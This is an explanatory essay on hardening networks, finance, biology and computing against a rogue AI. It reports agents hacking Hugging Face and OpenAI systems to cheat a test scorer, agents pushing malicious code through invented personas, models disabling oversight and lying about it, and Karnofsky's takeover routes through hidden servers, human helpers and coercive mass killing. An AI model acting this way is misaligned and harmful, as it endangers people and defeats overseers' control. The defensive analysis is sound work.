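# Hardening Society Against Rogue AI: Networks, Biology, Money and Computing Power

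## What does it mean to harden society against a rogue AI?

Hardening society against rogue AI means changing the systems that an AI outside anyone's control would attack or exploit, rather than the AI itself, so that it would gain less from them. These systems include company networks, water plants, DNA suppliers, banks and data centres. The idea took shape in AI safety research, but most of its tools are older and come from cybersecurity, public health, financial regulation and disaster planning. Its proponents mostly present it as a complement to building AI systems that do what people intend, in case a developer fails to do so.

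### Why an AI system might gather resources

More money, computing power and access make almost any goal easier to reach, and a system that someone has switched off can reach very few goals. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, claiming that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general claim instrumental convergence, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes earning money and persuading other agents to help among its examples. A misaligned system, one whose objectives differ from what its developers or users intended, may therefore start to gather resources without being asked, which is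 known as power-seeking.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out six steps to catastrophe proposed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that take many actions by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, aligned agents, which pursue what their developers or users intend, turn out to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some misaligned agents seek power over people. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until humanity has lost all its power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe. Alignment research works on the third and fourth steps. Hardening works on the fifth, and a defender can pursue it while accepting the first four.

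Thorstad himself does not accept that an AI system would pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that an AI system would have to care very little about such things to find disempowering humanity acceptable, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that it would care so little. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would act when it can use tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory tests in which models told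 to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown, because without knowing the goals one cannot always rank its options by how much power they bring. He concludes that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This case matters to defenders because an agent's chance depends partly on the agent and partly on how well the world around it resists, and people can change that resistance without knowing anything about the agent's goals.

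### Stopping it at the source or at the target

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on work by the think tank RAND, names two places to contain a very capable AI: at the source, or at the target when it tries to do harm. Training, human oversight and confinement all act at the source. Eliezer Yudkowsky tested confinement over a decade ago in his "AI box" experiment, in which he played a superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He often succeeded. Hardening means strengthening the targets, so that a bank turns down the AI's account application, for example, or a pump ignores commands from outside the plant.

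Source-side safety requires the developer's cooperation, and it can fail without anyone noticing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if trainers penalise the power-seeking they can see, they may end up rewarding discreet power-seeking. Target-side safety doesn't require the developer's cooperation, and it works the same way whether the AI is misaligned or is faithfully serving a criminal, a hostile state or a company bent on taking over. It also covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A careless or malicious user can strip whatever alignment the developer put into these models. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* counts this breadth as the approach's great advantage, but asks whether anyone can protect so many targets, which include food, water, vehicles and weapons.

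Computing power falls on both sides of the divide, because an AI runs on it and it is also one of the first things a rogue AI would try to get more of. A cloud company's checks on its customers therefore fall partly on each side.

### Loss of control, decisive resources, resilience

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own course outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". They distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions that they lose control. Rogue AI belongs to the active form.

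*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between a loss of control that is "extremely costly" to reverse and one that is "impossible" to reverse. A society can plan its response to the first but can only prevent the second. Reversal becomes impossible once the AI has decisive resources, enough that humans could no longer stop or undo what it does. (Gruetzemacher uses Bostrom's phrase, a decisive strategic advantage.) He wants to change infrastructure and institutions so that an AI cannot reach this threshold, and a loss of control that would have been impossible to reverse is extremely costly instead. This aim is more modest than preventing all harm, and it provides a standard for judging hardening measures.

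Gruetzemacher also expects hardening to have some deterrent effect, because an AI system assessing its chances of a takeover would face more uncertainty. This seems right for a system that weighs its prospects and has something to lose. But a system that expects its developers to retrain or delete it anyway loses very little by trying, so hardening has to work by making the attempt fail.

Hardening is one part of resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks. Hardening is the "resist" part, which means making a shock less likely or less severe before it comes. Absorbing means keeping critical functions going during the shock, recovering means restoring normal function afterwards, and adapting means changing things so that the next shock does less damage. The document isn't consistent in its usage, since its glossary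 leaves "resist" out. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) also inherits a tension from resilience studies, because coping with a shock means preserving a system as it was, while adapting may mean replacing it.

### From a capability to its impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path from an AI capability to serious damage into five steps: someone develops the capability, it diffuses to more people, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to their recipients, in this case employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the emails work and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes when a foreign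 state buys the files and copies a weapon. A footnote adds that where control has been lost, there need be no "user". A rogue AI would carry out the third step itself.

Developers can intervene early by declining to build a capability, training a model to refuse certain requests, or limiting who gets access and how fast. Bernardi and colleagues call these interventions capability-modifying. They call all later interventions adaptation, which means reducing the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of spread. They compare the two approaches to the two halves of climate policy, cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

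Adaptation comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or more expensive to attempt. Defence accepts that the attempt happens and lowers the chance that it succeeds. Remedy accepts that it succeeds and limits what follows. Since each kind takes the previous step as given, one can write the expected damage from a single line of attack as a product:

expected damage = P(attempt) × P(harm, given an attempt) × average damage, given harm

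Halving each of the three factors cuts the damage to an eighth, so several mediocre measures in a row can be worth more than one good one. But this calculation overstates the protection because it covers only one line of attack, and an intelligent adversary that finds one route closed will look for another.

Bernardi and colleagues note that avoidance can work through denial, by cutting off resources or equipment that a harmful act requires, or through a credible threat of punishment. Prison deters people, but it is unclear what would deter software that can copy itself, so avoidance has to rely mostly on denial when the threat is a rogue AI.

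### Why restricting the capability wears out

Bernardi and colleagues think developers cannot keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for good. If they could, the later steps would matter much less. The main reason they cannot is that training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

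Better algorithms and chips make it cheaper to develop a model with any given level of capability. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level therefore applies to more and smaller developers over time, perhaps eventually to individual citizens, and policing them all would be impractical and undesirable. A rule that covers only the leading models stays workable for longer, but it exempts all other models, which after a while will include some with the same capabilities that made the leading models dangerous when the rule was written.

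In the meantime, safeguards on AI models do not reliably prevent misuse. Some developers release models without them, as the French company Mistral has done with some of its models, and small teams that have a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. The weights of Meta's Llama appeared online one week after the company began offering them to researchers on request. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, because a model without virology information is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

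The price comparison covers one fixed level of performance, now a modest one, and the tenfold drop is a vendor's own claim. We can't infer from this comparison when a model that can run a long intrusion campaign by itself will be cheap. I think the cost argument shows that restriction will work only for a limited, unknown time, not that it is useless. To use that time, Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release and want defenders to have the best models find and fix software flaws before widely available models can exploit them. This second idea overlaps with d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation.

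For rogue AI in particular, diffusion increases the number of developers who all have to keep control of their systems. If each of 29 organisations had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 25%. The 1% is invented, and real failures would hardly be independent, but a strategy that needs every developer to succeed does become more fragile as the number of developers grows.

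### An attack on a water utility

Suppose a rogue AI tries to break into a city's water utility, stop the pumps, and demand money to restart them. This example is adapted from Bernardi and colleagues, who imagine terrorists using AI against critical infrastructure. The target is plausible, since state-level attackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities and undermined Iran's nuclear infrastructure without help from AI. In this example, the initial harm occurs when the pumps stop.

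Avoidance happens before the attempt begins. The utility takes its operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, off the public internet so that the AI can't find a pump controller from outside. It also stops publishing the names and contact details of the engineers who hold the passwords, so the AI can't use them to write convincing emails.

Defence covers the case in which the AI tries anyway. Staff accounts require a password and a second proof of identity. The utility has already patched the known flaws in its software, perhaps using an AI tool to find them, and other utilities have warned it about intrusions they have seen. It has divided its network so that a stolen office login does not give access to the pumps, and a second employee must approve any command to shut them down.

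If the pumps stop anyway, remedy begins. Operators run the plant by hand, reserve tanks supply the hospitals, and engineers rebuild the control computers from copies kept offline, using a procedure they have practised. A compensation scheme spreads the cost. Sorting measures into these kinds takes judgement. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, list dividing a network as a way to absorb a shock, although here it may prevent the shock altogether.

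The framework covers what society loses. With a power-seeking AI, what the AI gains also matters, and limiting society's losses doesn't always limit those gains. An AI demanding a ransom loses its leverage once the water is flowing again, so a fast repair also hardens the target. But if the AI has used the break-in to copy customers' payment details or run its own software on the utility's servers, restoring the water takes nothing away from it. Denying it those gains would have required keeping it out, or finding and removing it.

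### From disasters and misuse to rogue AI

Much of this thinking came from other fields. Researchers on disasters, climate and public health had studied resilience for years, and the distinction between denial and punishment comes from military strategy. Bernardi and colleagues applied such ideas to advanced AI in three worked examples. Two concerned people misusing AI, to manipulate elections and to attack infrastructure. The third concerned the passive kind of loss of control, in which institutions come to rely on AI decision-makers.

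Government work has had a similar focus. *Navigating the uncharted*, which sets out the plans of a resilience team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. None of them is about an AI seeking power. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) comes closer to that subject by extending the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to AI agents, on the grounds that the companies deploying them make society more vulnerable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for resilience because many harms arise from interactions among AI systems, people and institutions, and aligning a model does not resolve them.

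Gruetzemacher, building on security research at RAND, applies resilience specifically to an AI that is working to defeat the response. This problem differs from disaster planning more than the shared vocabulary suggests, because a flood does not look for the weak point in a levee. Criminals do look for weak points, but at human speed and with some fear of arrest. Evidence from disaster planning may therefore carry over poorly, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context.

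## What would a rogue AI need to acquire, and how close do present systems come?

A rogue AI starts out on someone else's computers, with whatever access its developer or user gave it. To gain decisive resources, it would need a safe place to run, money, more computing power, access to other people's systems, human helpers, and finally some physical or destructive means. These needs loosely build on one another, but the AI could often substitute one resource for another, so a defender who cuts one off has to consider what the AI would use instead.

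### What each resource is for

A trained model is a large file that does nothing until suitable chips run it, and whoever controls the chips can stop it. A rogue AI therefore needs chips that its developers don't control. It could copy its file to servers elsewhere, which researchers call self-replication. It could also stay where it is and hide its activity from the developer, or find a person willing to run it. An open-weight model wouldn't have to secretly copy its file out, because the file is already public.

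Money pays for servers, services and people. An AI might earn it through remote work or trading, or steal it. It would need less money if it took computing power from hacked servers, or if a company paid the bills without knowing what it was paying for.

More computing power lets a rogue AI run more copies of itself at once. Software that runs more copies on the same chips can partly substitute for extra computing power, as can help from other AI systems that their owners already pay to run.

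Other people's systems hold passwords, bank accounts, spare chips, secrets useful for blackmail, and the controls of physical equipment. An AI can break into these systems, but people may also give it access because it is useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified over 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI agents use financial tools. Earlier connectors mostly let agents read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let them take actions such as transferring assets. AISI did not check whether the connectors could do everything their publishers claimed.

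Human helpers can sign leases, take deliveries, do laboratory work and hold property in their own names. An AI could pay, deceive or blackmail them, and many might never learn who employed them. It can do some things without helpers, such as renting a server, which rarely requires anyone to turn up in person. It would need robots to replace them in general manual work.

To keep running, a rogue AI would need to protect its hardware, because people can attack a data centre or cut its power. It could acquire weapons, take control of weapons that others have built, strike a deal with a government for protection, or make threats that nobody dares to test. In the long run, it would also need people or machines to generate electricity and replace broken chips.

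### Karnofsky's case for defeat without superintelligence

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that can do anything a remote worker can do, but no more. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. Many other accounts of AI takeover assume a system far more intelligent than any human, which invents new weapons and outplans everyone.

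The argument begins with a calculation based on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. A developer could then reuse the computing power that went into training:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years of work

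That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, which is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and they could make their own software more efficient. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

Humans could respond by switching off the servers, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to people. Or the AIs might find security holes in a company's servers and use the servers for themselves while faking the signs of honest work. From there they could recruit, expand to more sites, and build enough destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they already do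 with many small countries.

The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure, the same total computing power would support 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky notes that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, but would also mean a later date than the 2036 he assumes.

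Who controls the copies matters more. The 300 million belong to the developer and run on its hardware, so a rogue AI controls them only if most of them turn against their owners together. Copies of one model might well do so, since they share any flaw that training left in them, but systems from rival companies have less in common. Karnofsky argues that competing AIs wouldn't keep one another in check if they coordinated, which is true, but he assumes that they would coordinate.

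He makes a separate argument about a world with few AIs and plenty of computing power for sale, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In this scenario, a single AI hacks enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some people, earns money, and rents more servers until its allies are running a huge number of AIs. The AI can do this without a mass defection, but only through a long series of transactions with cloud companies, banks and individuals, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. Any trading profits would also have to come from other traders, who would have their own AI systems if these were on sale.

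Karnofsky's suggestion that a huge population of AIs could hide in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, fits badly with his own figures. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second (a round number for illustration) would run ten copies. Three hundred million copies would need 30 million of these chips, which would use a lot of electricity. A secret site with 1,000 chips would hold 10,000 copies. These could do serious damage if they were all skilled hackers or virologists, but they would have no advantage in numbers. More efficient software would let each chip run more copies, but nobody knows how many more.

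The argument shows that a large deployed population of AIs wouldn't need superhuman intelligence if they all turned against people at the same time and kept their hardware. For a single escaped system, most of the work would be growing from a few copies to millions, and hardening can make that growth slower and easier to detect.

### Elimination and coercion

Karnofsky says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But it also matters how easily people can take those resources away. An AI with vast computing power in one known building may lose it all in an afternoon, and a thousand servers may be decisive against a government that can't find them but only a nuisance otherwise. Resources become decisive when the AI can survive attempts to shut it down, can deter or defeat an attack, and has a supply of power and spare parts that people can't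 or won't cut off.

How much the AI needs also depends on how it plans to win. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would have to reach people everywhere, including those on islands and in bunkers, and then run power stations, mines and chip factories without human workers. If it killed everyone before it had enough robots to do that work, it would soon stop running.

Coercion requires much less. In a deliberately simple scenario from the debate over hardening, an AI kills 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, to show what it can do, and frightens the rest into submission. The AI needs one working weapon, a credible ability to use it again, a way to communicate its demands, and somewhere to survive in the meantime. It doesn't need factories or robots, because the survivors keep the power on and do the work.

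This makes coercion harder to defend against than extinction. Suppose better masks, shelters and medicines cut the death toll of an engineered pandemic from 90% of humanity to 1%. They would save over seven billion lives and rule out extinction by that route, but an AI using the pandemic for coercion would still have shown that it could kill about 80 million people. To defeat coercion by prevention alone, defenders would have to block every means of mass killing, including existing weapons.

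The scenario leaves out some weaknesses of coercion. The AI has to reveal itself and prove that it was responsible, which gives every government a reason to hunt for it. If it used a security flaw that engineers can fix within days, the threat ends once they fix it. The AI also has to convince people that obedience will spare them, since they have little reason to obey an AI they expect to kill them anyway. Defenders can exploit these weaknesses if they can attribute an attack quickly, repair the flaw and find the AI's servers. Small-scale coercion avoids much of this exposure. Karnofsky mentions threats against political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run many AIs, which might require only a stolen secret.

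### Tests of self-replication

AISI has tested models on some of the early steps with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. These skills include obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new machines, and staying there. Some tasks involve buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's trend data cover 11 of the 20 evaluations.

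AISI tested models on tasks that included obtaining money and computing power, copying a model onto the computers obtained, and keeping access to those computers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying a model and keeping access.

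The tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. To escape, an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had to pass four stages and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would pass all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). This calculation is only illustrative, since 60% is an average over tasks, the stages differ in difficulty, and an AI may be able to try again after a failure. But it shows how a model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to escape. Defenders may also have an advantage when an AI retries, because each attempt gives someone another chance to notice.

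The tests measure what models can do when someone sets them the task. AISI had found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously, but its data end in October 2025, and it acknowledges that its methods may underestimate what models can do. The agents of summer 2026 went well beyond what these results suggested in one respect, getting into other people's systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

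In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many tasks had no solution of the required kind, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used message logs and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a previously unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

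According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

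Their attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, but nobody has established that it was a response to the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day.

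Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had had more warning. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In early July, the security team rebuilt the software that agents had been using to communicate, which wiped their messages. Within days, new agents had another message board running. The messaging could resume without any earlier agent surviving the clean-up, because the new agents faced the same incentives and rediscovered the method.

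The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, rather than gather resources for themselves. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method, and they hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Yet the cheating became hard to separate from power-seeking. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. OpenAI likewise describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might be useful to the "collective". This counts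 as power-seeking, even though the agents' ultimate goal was to get a passing score.

The transcripts are also evidence on whether an AI would do something wrong merely because it was useful. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part, and one dropped its plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent vetoed it. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

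This incident gives Karnofsky's argument some evidence that AI agents can coordinate without their developers' permission. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. But they also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and occasionally impersonated each other by accident. Nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks, so the incident is little evidence of whether systems from different companies would cooperate.

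### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI also acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so that rate is a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere.

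In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The agents were looking for human help, one of the things a rogue AI would need, and the people they approached turned them down. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring then flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

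Here too the agents overreached on a task, and AISI says they were trying to solve the challenge it had set them. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but others broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), and it suits an agent that tries to carry out a request by means its owner would never have approved.

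The conditions of both sets of tests made such incidents more likely. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it applies to its public products, and in a later test its standard ChatGPT setup reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about everyday use, but better evidence of what an agent can reach when safeguards are missing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers had also found Anthropic and OpenAI models trying to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully.

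In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the organisations testing the agents supplied the computing power, and the agents stopped when their runs stopped. Code that an agent plants on a hacked server is not a copy of the model and has nothing to direct it once the model stops. A system running on hardware outside its developer's reach would not have this weakness. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. In 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate that open-source models trailed the best proprietary ones by four to eight months.

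## Can a defence hold against an attacker smarter than its designers?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past defences that human engineers had built, and a more capable system would presumably get past more of them. This might mean that no human design can keep out an attacker that understands it better than its makers do. Some AI safety researchers suspect that only a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, could stop another from taking over.

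Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025) that a designer may not need to outthink a superintelligence, because it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A safeguard would only have to rest on limits like these, which intelligence can't change. They offer this as a hypothesis for engineers to formalise and test, and don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

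### Limits that intelligence does not remove

The hypothesis builds on a RAND working paper by Geist and Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which looked for fundamental limits on what very capable AI could do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater ask which of these limits could support a safeguard.

Some limits are physical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several that would bind any superintelligence, including the speed of light and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. That minimum applies to each guess at an encryption key, however intelligent the attacker is. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If an AI erased a single bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^56 joules, or the Sun's entire output for some 3 × 10^22 years.

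A brilliant attacker would look for a mathematical shortcut rather than guess keys. Cryptographers believe that breaking a good cipher takes an infeasible amount of work, but nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use. SIKE, a candidate for a new US encryption standard, had survived years of expert scrutiny when two researchers, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke it in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core. A superintelligent AI might do the same to ciphers that people rely on now.

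Information theory provides a more reliable basis for defence, because it concerns what a message contains rather than how much work it takes to extract it. An attacker can't calculate something it has no information about. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that prediction has a related limit. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties from thermal noise and quantum effects grow until no forecaster, however intelligent, can predict what the system will do. An AI therefore couldn't work out a long takeover plan in advance and be sure of every step. It could still adapt as events unfolded, as human plotters do, so unpredictability makes a takeover riskier for the AI but doesn't rule it out.

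The limits of computing also work against defenders. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always say correctly whether it would do harm. If someone added a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program, the combined program would do harm if and only if the original finished. The checker could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do in every case. Some computer scientists conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. That conclusion holds for defences that have to predict what the AI will do, but not for a lock that stays shut for everyone without the key.

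### From a limit to a working safeguard

Security engineers describe a safeguard at several levels, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater want AI safety researchers to use the same vocabulary. A primitive is a building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher. A protocol defines how primitives work together. Practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol usable. A threat model is a precise description of what the attacker can do.

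One of Gruetzemacher's proposals shows how primitives, protocols and practices fit together. He wants autonomous robots to stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software can't override it. The primitive could be a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In a simple protocol, the robot would send out a new random number each day, the control centre would sign it, and a chip in the robot would cut power to the motors if no valid signature came back. The number has to be new each time, or an AI could record one authorisation and replay it for ever. Practices would cover who holds the signing key and what a surgical robot should do if the control centre goes offline during an operation.

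The design looks strong if the threat model assumes that the AI controls the robot's software and network connection but can't touch the chip. It looks much weaker if the AI has a human helper who can replace the chip. A claim that a system is secure therefore means little without a description of what the attacker can do, and nobody knows how to write that description for a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater deal with this by starting with a limited attacker and making it steadily more powerful.

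### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In one scenario, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan's abilities grow from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer of defence at each step.

Taking the keys offline protects them from an AI that searches networked computers. Faraday shielding, an enclosure of conducting material, blocks the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct a key. Post-quantum algorithms protect against a large quantum computer, which could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind much of today's encryption. They rely on other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on any machine. But SIKE, since broken, was one of these algorithms, so an AI that can discover new mathematics might defeat this layer too. Alice and Bob's last resort is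 the one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a list of random letters, as long as the message, that only the sender and receiver have. Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob, who runs a valve, to STOP, and the next four letters on their pad are QCXH. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each pad letter to the matching message letter, starting again from A when she passes Z. S (18) plus Q (16) is 34, which wraps round to 8, or I. The whole word becomes IVLW. Bob subtracts QCXH and recovers STOP.

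AIvan intercepts IVLW and tries every possible pad. QCXH gives STOP, and UGHJ gives OPEN. Each four-letter word comes from exactly one pad, and since Alice chose the pad's letters at random, every pad is equally likely. AIvan therefore can't guess the word any better with the intercepted letters than without them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. The proof holds whatever the attacker's intelligence, computing power or knowledge of physics.

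It does assume that the pad is truly random, nobody else has a copy, and Alice and Bob never use any part of it twice. A pad that software generates from a short starting number is only as hard to guess as that number, so the letters should come from a physical source such as thermal noise. If a pad is used twice, an attacker can subtract one coded message from the other, which cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between two ordinary texts. That is often enough to work out both. During the Second World War, a Soviet organisation printed some pad pages twice, and American codebreakers later read parts of the messages. The forum post *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, which proposes locking a superintelligence inside an unbreakable cipher, acknowledges that the one-time pad failed in that war in an unexpected way.

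The pad also keeps a message secret without protecting it from being changed. If AIvan correctly guesses that Alice's message is STOP, it can intercept IVLW, shift each letter by the difference between STOP and OPEN, and send Bob the result, ERBU. Bob subtracts QCXH as usual and reads OPEN. AIvan doesn't need to know the pad beforehand. For someone running a valve, this is far worse than eavesdropping. Alice can prevent it by adding an authentication tag, a short code that she calculates from the message and a second secret key. Some tags come with a guarantee that, like the pad's, holds however much computing power an attacker has. The attacker's chance of producing a valid tag stays below a small, known figure.

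Even with the tag, AIvan can see that Alice sent something, when, and how long it was. It can read the message on her computer before she encrypts it, or on Bob's after he decrypts it. Someone also has to deliver pads as long as all the messages the two will ever exchange, which is feasible for a few critical control links but not for a bank with millions of customers.

### Persuading the people who hold the keys

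AIvan could also try to persuade Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels, which are routes around a security protocol. They hypothesise that persuasion is never certain to work, and that an AI relying on it risks being detected. Gruetzemacher builds his strategy on this idea. He wants engineers to block the attacks that reliably work, so that an AI has to use ones that may fail.

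The strategy depends on persuasion being hard, and recent evidence is discouraging. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

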